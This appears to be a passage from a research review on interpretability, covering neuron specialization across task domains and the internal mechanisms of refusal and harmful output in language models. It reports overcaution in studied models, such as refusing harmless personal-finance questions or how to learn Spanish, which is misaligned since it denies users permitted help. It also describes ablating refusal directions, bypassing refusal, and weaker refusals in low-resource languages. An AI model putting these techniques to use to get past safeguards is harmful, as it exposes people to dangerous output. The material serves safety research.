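The six models had 24 to 123 billion weights, many more than the models in Li and Subramani's study. For each task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

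Pairs of tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for pairs in different domains. When the researchers sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains.

To test whether these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues found the top neurons for one task and altered them while the model performed another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points if they were not. The researchers left out cases where both tasks were the same, so the 25.9 points measure how far the damage carries over to related tasks. In the table, the figures for other domains show the effect of altering neurons from the domain in the left column.

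| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language neurons were the most selective. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker because the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

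The large losses partly reflect how the researchers altered the neurons. In one 32-billion-weight Qwen model, giving formal-reasoning neurons their activations from the alternative prompt lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points. Accuracy in other domains fell by 2.7 and 0.7 points respectively, so both changes mainly affected formal tasks, but the model could still do most of those tasks with these neurons set to zero.

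Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, which might explain why they use the same neurons. Han and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77 percent of the time on language tasks, but only 3 to 9 percent of the time in the other domains. Those scores were below the 25 percent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. Although GPT-2 received the same prompts as the larger models, its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

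This control shows that similar wording is not enough to produce the pattern, but not that the larger models group tasks purely by the kind of reasoning involved. A model that can't do a task has little machinery for it, so the control can't show what that machinery is organized around in models that can. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and many arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. Some of the shared neurons may deal with these features of the format. Han and colleagues found that overlap was still higher within domains after they adjusted for several measures of prompt similarity, but those measures may not capture everything about the format.

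Han and colleagues suggest that specialization reduces interference. A detective novel may require a model to follow the grammar, infer a suspect's motives and work out the path of a bullet at the same time. Separate neurons would help keep these computations apart, and would also let the model learn about one domain without disrupting another. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain specializes to save energy, but a language model uses about the same energy however many of its neurons are active. The results therefore suggest that specialization can arise without pressure to save energy, though Han and colleagues did not test whether interference is the cause.

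### Reconciling the two studies

Tasks can share most of their components even when their neurons are specialized, because each component contains many neurons. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216. If addition depends on ten neurons in a block and grammar depends on ten others, the two tasks share the block but none of those neurons. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models. The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers, but were largely different for each domain. Language also used a substantial number in the early layers. An analysis of only the MLP blocks would have found heavy overlap between the domains.

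The two studies' neuron-level results also agree. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between the neuron circuits of most tasks, with one clear exception, a pair of science question sets that are two halves of the same benchmark. Han and colleagues studied many more closely related tasks, which let them see that neurons are often specific to a domain rather than a single task.

Specialization between domains is far from complete. Han and colleagues found an overlap of 3.0 percent between domains, which is small but about 60 times the 0.05 percent expected if two tasks each used a random 0.1 percent of a model's neurons. Paired prompts might also hide additional sharing, because any neurons that help with every task but are equally active on both prompts in each pair would not appear in any of the circuits.

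The measured overlap also depends on how many neurons researchers count. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent between them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains only about 2.6 percent at this size. In the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, altering the larger sets lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points outside them, compared with 18.3 and 2.0 points for the smaller sets. Neurons that matter somewhat less to a task are more widely shared than the most important ones, which are fairly specialized.

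Neurons have a disadvantage as a unit of analysis because different examples of a task tend to use different ones. Li and Subramani measured how much of the circuit for a single input belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. With integrated gradients, the median was 88.6 percent for components but only 3.9 percent for neurons. Even so, ablating the few neurons that recurred often seriously impaired performance on the task.

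Ablating the neuron circuit for the task with two names did not affect the models' accuracy on that task. Li and Subramani examined the task more closely in Gemma 2 2B, using directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 directions shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating the most important directions for each example made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared directions represent the sentence template, while the directions that select the name vary from one example to the next.

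Researchers can also build circuits from the directions of sparse autoencoders, each of which is supposed to represent a single concept. In Gemma 2 2B, these circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only somewhat more consistent across examples. Their main advantage was that they were smaller, with an average of 226 directions compared with 2,242 neurons.

### Is there a language network or a multiple-demand network?

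Neuroscientists find the human language network by looking for regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (2025) applied this test to language models and found that zeroing the selected neurons harmed performance on language tasks. Hanna and colleagues doubt that these neurons form a language network. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so they are likely to show large differences between almost any two kinds of text. Zeroing them may also damage the model in general.

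The results of Han and colleagues are less open to this objection. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, kept activations within a realistic range, and checked for damage outside language. In one example, they asked the 32-billion-weight Qwen model how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its top language neurons zeroed, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right, while zeroing its top physical-reasoning neurons left its grammar intact but made its physics wrong. This resembles the double dissociations that neuropsychologists look for in patients, though it is only one question.

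The human language network responds similarly to grammar and word meaning, so a close counterpart in a model should serve many language tasks. The evidence for this is mixed. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.15 between the circuits for two language tasks, only slightly more than the 0.11 between a language task and a task that required reasoning or knowledge. They then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task when the rest of the model received activations from the alternative prompt. On a scale where 1 means normal performance and 0 means none, the median was 0.11 between language tasks. Between a language task and one of the others, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit. Language circuits were therefore slightly more alike in what they could do than in the connections they used.

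A multiple-demand network would be harder to identify. Han and colleagues grouped arithmetic, logic and code together because people use the multiple-demand network for all three, and these tasks did share neurons in the models. But the human network also responds to difficulty in any kind of task. The neurons shared in the models might be specific to formal reasoning, and might not respond when the model is given a hard question about a person's motives.

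Han and colleagues' method could not have detected neurons that respond to difficulty, because they deliberately made the two prompts in each pair about equally complex. For example, adding 16 to 86 is no harder than adding 15 to 86. Neurons that became more active on hard problems of every kind would be equally active on both prompts and score zero. The low overlap between formal and physical reasoning is therefore weak evidence against a general-purpose network.

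In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged the units of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that handles text, images and sound, on a simulated sheet of cortex. They trained the model further so that neighboring units would respond in similar ways, then gave it tests designed for the human brain. Separate clusters of units responded more to sentences than to made-up words (a test for the language network), more to arithmetic than to stories (the multiple-demand network), and more to questions about false beliefs than to questions about outdated photographs (a network for understanding other minds).

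The test for the multiple-demand network compared multi-step arithmetic problems with questions about stories that required little calculation. The arithmetic was harder, but it also involved numbers, so the cluster might respond to difficulty or to numbers. To separate the two, researchers could give a model easy and hard versions of arithmetic, grammar and social problems, and look for neurons whose activity rises with difficulty in all three. If ablating those neurons hurt performance more on the hard versions than on the easy ones, the model would have something much closer to a multiple-demand network.

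The 17 components that all six tasks use in Llama-3.2-3B do not provide this evidence either. A part can be necessary for every task without working harder on difficult ones, much as the brain needs blood for easy and hard problems alike.

### The same head can play different roles

A part of a model that two tasks share may do different things in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* by giving models the same facts and changing only the question. Each prompt stated whether A connected to B, B to C, and A to C. One question asked whether both steps of the path from A through B to C were present. The other asked about the direct connection from A to C.

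The researchers pushed the output of one attention head slightly in each direction and measured how later parts of the model responded. The effects depended on the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, when the question was about the direct connection instead of the path. Its influence on a later point in the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. The set of influences also changed in the four other models, which had up to 14 billion weights.

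In another experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task without changing the prompt. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B whether the first connection on a numbered list was present. In an early layer, they then added the average difference between the activations for questions about the second connection and those for questions about the first. In all 512 cases where the two questions had different answers, both models gave the answer for the connection that the prompt had not asked about. Random changes to the activations did not change the answers.

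When the answers changed, so did the information carried by two later heads, even though their weights stayed the same. Before the edit, the heads responded mainly to the first fact. After it, the second fact's share of their response was 79 and 97 percentage points higher in Gemma and 69 and 92 points higher in Qwen.

We could reasonably say that the heads' function changed, because they passed on one fact before the edit and another after it. We could also reasonably say that their function was always to pass on whichever fact the task called for. The second description fits Anderson's theory of neural reuse, in which a part's basic operation stays much the same while its uses multiply. But it does not fully explain the changes in the heads' influence, since a head's effect on later parts also depends on what those parts are doing.

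Mohapatra and Bassett tested this dependence by training Gemma and Qwen on a question that required two connections to be present. When a given connection could affect the answer, the same push to an earlier head produced a larger response in a later head than when it could not. The response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen.

Restoring either head's original output after the edit reversed at most about 1.6 percent of the change in the model's preference between the two answers, so most of the switch from one question to the other must have come from many other parts of the model. A head can therefore belong to the circuits for two tasks, respond to different information in each, and still contribute little to either answer. The tasks share that head, but an intervention on it may affect them quite differently.

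## Refusal: many reasons to decline and a partly shared way of declining

Language models decline requests for many reasons. A request may be dangerous, require an ability the model lacks, or omit necessary information. If every refusal depended on the same internal mechanism, a developer could strengthen them all with a single intervention, but would struggle to make a model refuse more requests about weapons without also making it decline ordinary questions more often.

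Declining involves at least three steps: recognizing a reason to decline, deciding to decline, and wording the reply. A model that answers a dangerous question in Tajik may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and answered anyway. These failures look the same in the output but need different fixes. The ability to write the harmful answer is distinct from refusal, and Orgad and colleagues measured the two separately.

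Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Joad and colleagues compared this method with the judgments of three people on replies to 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only looked unsafe. Where the three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0 percent of the time, and the WildGuard classifier did so 96.3 percent of the time. Phrase matching is less reliable for models that reason at length before they answer, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026). Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only replies that object to harm, while Joad and colleagues also count replies in which the model says it is unable to do something.

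### From one direction to several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in chat models' activations strongly influenced refusal. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests, and strengthening it made them decline harmless ones. They computed the direction by taking the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. But the models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so this difference mixes recognizing harm with refusing.

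*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) describes two corrections from the following year. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, and showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different tokens.

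Joad and colleagues also report evidence that the usual direction is not a general signal for refusal. Models sometimes refuse harmless prompts by mistake. If the usual direction represented refusal in general, it should resemble the average difference between harmless prompts that a model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The direction for mistaken refusals was less stable than the usual one, but not nearly enough to explain such a low figure. When researchers computed each direction twice, from separate halves of the data, the two versions had a similarity of 0.77 for mistaken refusals and 0.92 for the usual direction.

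The distance between a model's harmfulness and refusal directions may vary by layer. *HARC* (2026) found that in a Llama and a Qwen model, the two directions were close together in the middle layers and farthest apart in the late ones. An intervention on one direction might therefore affect the other more in some layers than in others.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concerned safety, policy or professional limits, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified advice. Two concerned the model's abilities, covering requests it could not carry out and requests that treated it as a human being. Another two were responses to incomplete requests and to questions with no definite answer. The last came from a benchmark for over-refusal, the mistaken refusal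 of harmless requests.

Only 18 of the 55 pairs of refusal directions in Gemma had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, the range Joad and colleagues describe as typical, and 26 had higher ones. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were the closest, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost at right angles, at −0.06. The directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities and missing information formed another. When Joad and colleagues recomputed the direction for one kind of refusal from different prompts, the results nearly always had a similarity above 0.95, so small samples don't explain these differences. Some of the separation might reflect subject matter, because a request about burglary differs from an incomplete request in more than the reason for declining it.

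The similarities are also hard to interpret. For ten of the 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues subtracted an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes the directions look alike even if the kinds have nothing in common. For example, if the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the harmless average to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. A similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore poor evidence that two kinds of refusal share anything, and the case for a shared component has to rest on interventions.

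Joad and colleagues first amplified each direction and tested the models on 100 harmful prompts, which the models should refuse, and 100 harmless ones. The unaltered models refused 50 percent of each group. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 percent of the harmless ones. The results were similar in Llama and Qwen, except that the direction for incomplete requests left both of Qwen's refusal rates at about 50 percent.

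Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control that turns refusal up or down, with nearly identical trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal. However, any two directions that make a model refuse almost everything will have nearly identical trade-offs, so weaker steering is more informative. In one test with weaker steering, Llama started out refusing 44 percent of harmful prompts and 26 percent of harmless ones. The six safety directions raised refusal of harmful prompts to between 56 and 60 percent, and the four directions for missing abilities and missing information raised it to between 46 and 55 percent. Refusal of harmless prompts rose to between 30 and 34 percent with both groups. The safety directions were therefore somewhat better at targeting harmful requests, but this advantage disappeared as the steering grew stronger.

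Ablating a safety direction separated the kinds more clearly. The table gives the results for Gemma, which refused all of these prompts before the ablation.

| Reason for declining | Refusals that remained |
|---|---|
| Safety, policy or professional limits (six kinds) | 0% to 15% |
| Over-refusal benchmark | 4% |
| Missing ability (two kinds) | 45% for both |
| Missing information (two kinds) | 34% and 45% |

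Ablating the safety direction eliminated more than half of the refusals made for reasons other than safety, so these refusals share a good deal with safety refusals. But some remained, so they must also depend partly on something the safety direction does not capture. Joad and colleagues report that 30% to 50% typically remained across the three models, though a few figures were lower, including 11% for incomplete requests in Llama. They chose the prompts by what Gemma refused, so Llama and Qwen may have answered some of them even before the ablation.

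In another of their tests, which used a mixed set of prompts, ablating the direction for any single kind of refusal reversed at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which ablating one safety direction removed nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals. Ablating a direction based on all 11 kinds had a much broader effect in all three models. Because ablating a direction removes only one dimension of the activations, this broader effect is good evidence that the kinds of refusal share a component, even if the direction for a single kind does not always capture it.

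### Shared features and different wording

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of the common component. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. Any two kinds shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 61. The remaining features were specific to one or a few kinds, such as those for legal disclaimers in replies to requests for advice.

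These counts probably overstate the size of the shared core. Khindkar and Povarova note that only about 91 features are active at a time in an autoencoder of this type, so a list of 1,000 may include many that have little to do with refusal. Steering with only the top ten features for each kind provides stronger evidence. It increased refusal and over-refusal much as the original directions had, while random sets of ten had much weaker effects.

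Some shared features also seem to mean different things in different contexts. Joad and colleagues used GPT-4 to label features from the prompts that activated them most. GPT-4 associated one feature with malware and the exposure of private information when the prompts concerned crime, and with requests to translate or transcribe an attachment when the prompts asked for abilities the model lacked. The feature might represent something common to both, or the labels might only describe whichever prompts GPT-4 was given.

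The directions differed most in how they made a model word its refusals. In Gemma, steering along the direction for refusing unsupported requests made the model cite its limited abilities in all 25 test replies, even though the requests were harmful. The safety directions mostly produced objections to harm or illegality. This pattern was weaker in the other models. For example, steering Llama along the direction for requests that treat it as human produced safety objections more often than statements about its abilities.

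### Refusing harm and protecting the system prompt

Khindkar and Povarova examined a kind of refusal that Joad and colleagues did not, in which a model declines to reveal its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives it before the conversation starts). They identified one set of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B that were more active for harmful requests than for ordinary questions, and another set that were more active for questions about the model's own instructions, then ablated each set.

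| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | System-prompt questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
| System-prompt features | 95% | 35% |

The model continued to answer all the ordinary questions, and ablating random features had no effect. One half of this apparent double dissociation is weak, because the 35 percent comes from a program that looks for the wording of refusals. A language model also classified the replies, and its labels show that ablating the system-prompt features mostly turned formal refusals into vaguer deflections. Formal refusals fell from 65 to 40 percent and deflections rose from 35 to 50 percent. Only 10 percent of replies were neither, so the model disclosed little more than before. The samples were also small, at 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind.

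Even a clean double dissociation would not rule out shared parts, just as it doesn't in the brain. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated harm features near the model's output, the model also revealed more about its instructions. They favor two separate mechanisms because the two kinds of refusal depended on different depths of the model. But the effect near the output suggests that both mechanisms may still use the same components to word the reply.

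The wording of a refusal can change while the decision to refuse stays the same. Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction while Gemma responded to questions about its instructions. The model still declined more than 80 percent of the time, but the frequency of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16. Adding the system-prompt direction to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to only 2.75 per 100 tokens.

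Gemma refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions when the researchers activated the harm features, and none of 150 when they activated random features instead. With the harm features active, it once refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". These features evidently affect both whether the model refuses and the reasons it gives.

### What refusal depends on in different models

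A model could decline harmful requests because it detects harm, or because it draws on a broader representation of right and wrong. In the second case, an intervention on refusal is more likely to also affect the model's moral judgment.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgments. The experiment copied activations from one request in each pair into the run on the other, but only along directions that represent moral content, and measured how much of the full effect on refusal and on moral judgment this partial copy reproduced. With three moral directions, it reproduced 27 percent of the effect on refusal and 46 percent of the effect on judgment. With 16 directions, the share rose to 66 percent for judgment but was still only 24 percent for refusal.

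A single direction for harm accounted for about as much of the effect on refusal as the whole set of moral directions. OLMo therefore seems to decline requests mainly because it detects harm, and to make little use of other moral information. The evidence is inconclusive because the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall difference between refusal and judgment included zero.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, so its refusals seem to draw on broad moral content. Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B depended on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction resembled the harm direction more than it did the other moral directions, but this evidence is only correlational.

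Spillover followed the same pattern in the two models with the clearest results. Ablating the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, while ablating random directions left it at about 75. Ablating OLMo's refusal direction changed its accuracy by only about 2 points. But OLMo refused only 25 percent of the test requests before ablation, so there was less refusal to remove.

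Researchers also disagree about whether safety training creates the mechanism for refusal or adapts an existing one. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models often refuse harmful requests before any safety training, and suggested that the training amplifies existing circuitry. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in OLMo before and after safety training and found a similarity of only 0.155. This is higher than chance, but it suggests that much of OLMo's final refusal mechanism is new.

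### Refusal across languages

Translating requests is a good way to test how far a refusal direction transfers, because translation changes a request's wording but not its meaning. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction taken from one language worked almost perfectly in others, as long as the model reliably refused harmful requests in the first language. Yet models that decline a request in English often answer it in another language.

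Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most layers contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In the middle of the model, the direction for harm was nearly the same in every language. Its average similarity was 0.95 between pairs of the five Indian languages tested and 0.90 between English and an Indian language.

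The languages diverged after that. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most strongly correlated with harm. The Jaccard index between the lists for English and the Indian languages was 0.43 in the middle of the model and 0.03 at the end, which is no more than chance. In this model, the languages seem to share the recognition of harm but differ in the machinery that turns it into a refusal. The evidence about experts is correlational, but an intervention supports the claim that recognition is shared. Strengthening the harm direction made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size had about a fifth of the effect on harmful requests.

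This happened even though the harm direction was almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied refusal, with a similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. Evidently, one signal can trigger another without being aligned with it. The low similarity conflicts with *HARC*, which found the harm and refusal directions close together in the middle layers. The two studies used different models, and their refusal directions may not represent the same thing.

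The side effects of strengthening refusal at a later stage depended on which part of the model was changed. Some attention output near the end of Sarvam-30B worked against refusal. Halving it made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and raised its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by only 9 percent. Doubling the output of the experts that promoted refusal more than doubled perplexity and garbled the replies.

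Results are worse for languages that are rarer in training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B with prompts designed to get around its refusals. The model complied with 5 percent of them in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 62 percent in Yoruba, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian, but lowered it only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. Ivanova notes that Wang and colleagues found a similarly limited effect in Yoruba.

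Directions from Bashkir and Tajik did even less. To test them, Ivanova ablated each one and measured whether compliance increased. In Tajik there was little room for an increase, so she calculated the share of the available room that the ablation used up:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where c is the fraction of harmful requests that the model answered. A rise from 0.92 to 0.96, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. The Tajik direction had a Δ of 0 in Tajik itself. The Bashkir direction had a Δ of −1.30 in Bashkir, because compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.72 instead of rising. Neither direction seems to represent refusal reliably in its own language, let alone in others.

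Qwen also separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly in these languages. On a scale where 1 means the two groups are perfectly distinct and 0 means they overlap, it scored 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and less than 0.09 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. This suggests that Qwen's failure begins with recognizing harm, unlike Sarvam-30B's. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports both patterns. Probes could still detect harm in languages such as Hindi and Turkish where models often complied, but they did little better than chance for Yoruba and Zulu in late layers.

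If languages share some of the machinery for refusal, training that machinery might improve safety in all of them. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then traced which of these neurons in neighboring layers were active together or influenced each other, and called these connections safety pathways. English shared some of its pathways with each of the nine other languages studied. Disrupting the shared pathways made models answer many more harmful requests, while disrupting the same number of random pathways had little effect.

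Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights in the English pathways, which include all the shared ones, on harmful requests and suitable refusals in several languages. This changed less than 1 percent of each model's weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models still answered on one multilingual benchmark.

| Weights trained | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
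|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| All weights | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| Safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The choice of weights mattered a great deal in Qwen and much less in Llama, where training random pathways achieved most of the improvement. In Gemma, a common method that trains a small set of added weights did as well as training the safety pathways. General ability changed little. Llama's score went from 40.7 to 40.9 percent on multilingual mathematics and from 51.9 to 51.4 percent on a knowledge test.

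The improvement also extended to languages absent from the training data. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma five times, leaving out one language each time (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali), and tested it on the missing language. The share of harmful requests it answered fell from an average of 10.1 percent to 3.9 percent. The shared pathways may not explain this result, because they did not repeat the test with other training methods, and training all the weights might have carried over to new languages too.

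### Refusal in reasoning models

A chat model without a reasoning stage usually begins to refuse or comply in the first words of its reply. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which may run to many paragraphs, and whether it refuses could be determined at any point in that chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026), using four open models and 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They had each model generate five chains of thought for every prompt and five replies from every chain.

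In all four models, replies varied much less when they shared a chain of reasoning than when they came from different chains, so the decision to refuse was not settled before the reasoning began. In a version of Llama trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, small differences in the first sentence of the chain sometimes determined whether it refused. GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about safety rules, reached its decision more gradually. Reblitz-Richardson found that changing GPT-OSS's reasoning could turn compliance into refusal and refusal into compliance, although these tests involved only 7 and 10 requests.

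Sarvam-30B behaved similarly. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at a single step, its effect faded within a few layers and never reached the output. The model refused only when they added the direction at every step of generation. In these models, the decision to refuse seems to build up over the text, so a single-step intervention that works on a chat model may not be enough.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also ablated refusal directions in their four models. Harmful compliance rose in all four, which confirms that the directions help cause refusal, but the effect was less reliable than in earlier work on chat models. Ablation also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. Arditi and colleagues had found hardly any such loss in chat models.

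One explanation is that refusal and general reasoning share more circuitry in these models. Another is that long chains of thought magnify small disturbances, since an error at one step can spoil everything that follows. If so, almost any intervention, even one unrelated to refusal, would reduce performance more in a reasoning model. Ablating random directions and measuring how much performance drops on the same reasoning tests would help distinguish the two explanations.

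## Producing harmful answers: a mechanism shared across kinds of harm

A model that does not refuse a harmful request still needs the ability to write the answer. Orgad and colleagues studied this ability separately by bypassing refusal and measuring how harmful the answers were. They asked whether models use the same weights to write malware, hate speech and other harmful material, and whether removing those weights would leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. Few experiments test so directly both how many kinds of harm a safety intervention covers and what else it affects.

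### Finding the weights

Orgad and colleagues started with about 400 harmful requests and answers. For each answer they calculated the loss

L = −log p(answer | request),

which is low when the model finds the answer easy to produce. They then gave each weight w the score

I = w × ∂L/∂w,

averaged over all the answers. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. Suppose w is 0.5. If the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and zeroing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, so the weight helps to produce harmful answers. If the gradient is +0.2, zeroing the weight lowers the loss and makes harmful answers easier. Orgad and colleagues therefore pruned only weights with strongly negative scores.

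When they scored the weights on about 400 ordinary instructions, they ignored each score's sign to protect any weight with a large influence in either direction. They then removed the protected weights from the harm list, which left 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all weights to prune, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm list initially contained the top 0.004 percent of weights, but the final cut was at most 0.001 percent. This implies that at least three quarters of the listed weights were also needed for ordinary instructions. The separable part of the mechanism is what remained after excluding these shared weights.

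### Effects on harm and on ordinary ability

An automatic classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1 according to how willingly the model complied and how specific and relevant its information was. An answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful scores low. With refusal bypassed, pruning lowered the scores of three models by 82 to 95 percent on requests similar to those used to find the pruned weights. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

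Pruning worked less well on new requests from another dataset. Under the strongest bypass in the main experiments, it lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.13, but the 32-billion-weight one scored 0.46. Against five other kinds of attack, the reductions ranged from 32 percent to more than 99 percent. Pruning reduced harmful output in every model, but often left a good deal of it.

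Pruned models that could still refuse usually did, while those that could not often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that pruning impairs the ability to write harmful answers, rather than only making refusal more likely.

Two control experiments confirm that the choice of weights matters. Pruning random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model affected neither harm nor ordinary ability. Pruning the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harm less and, in Llama, damaged instruction following more.

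Pruning mostly preserved the models' ordinary abilities. Llama's accuracy on trivia fell from 68 to 64 percent, and its average on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 63 to 58 percent. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost about 4 percentage points on each measure. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code also changed little. The largest drop was in instruction following. Orgad and colleagues read the answers and found that the pruned models had become overcautious.

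The researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance to look for damage to abilities closer to the pruning's target. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so legitimate advice might depend on some of the same weights. The pruned Llama refused 70.1 percent of the harmless questions, up from 2.3 percent. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but began with an apology 73.0 and 45.9 percent of the time, which they never did before pruning. General benchmarks alone would have missed most of these side effects.

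### From one kind of harm to another

Orgad and colleagues tested how far the effect of pruning extends across five kinds of harm: malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. They used examples of one kind to find weights, pruned those weights, and measured the model's harmful answers of another kind. They excluded examples that belonged to both kinds, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the test concerned privacy.

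Pruning the weights for any one kind of harm substantially reduced most of the others. Pruning the malware weights, for example, also affected hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, which have little to do with malware. The weights for two different kinds of harm also overlapped, with consistently higher Jaccard indices than for a kind of harm and trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

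The low overlap with trivia is partly a result of the method, since Orgad and colleagues had excluded the weights needed for ordinary instructions. The overlap between kinds of harm is more informative because it remained after this step. However, harmful answers tend to be long and instructive, while trivia answers are short, so some of the shared weights may handle a style of answer that models use for many harmful requests. A closer comparison would be harmless requests for detailed instructions, such as how to rebuild a bicycle wheel.

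Some evidence suggests that models also recognize different harms in a similar way. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B. In almost every layer, one direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation among the 55 probe directions. But they trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones. Anything that harmful prompts have in common, including their wording, would make the directions alike.

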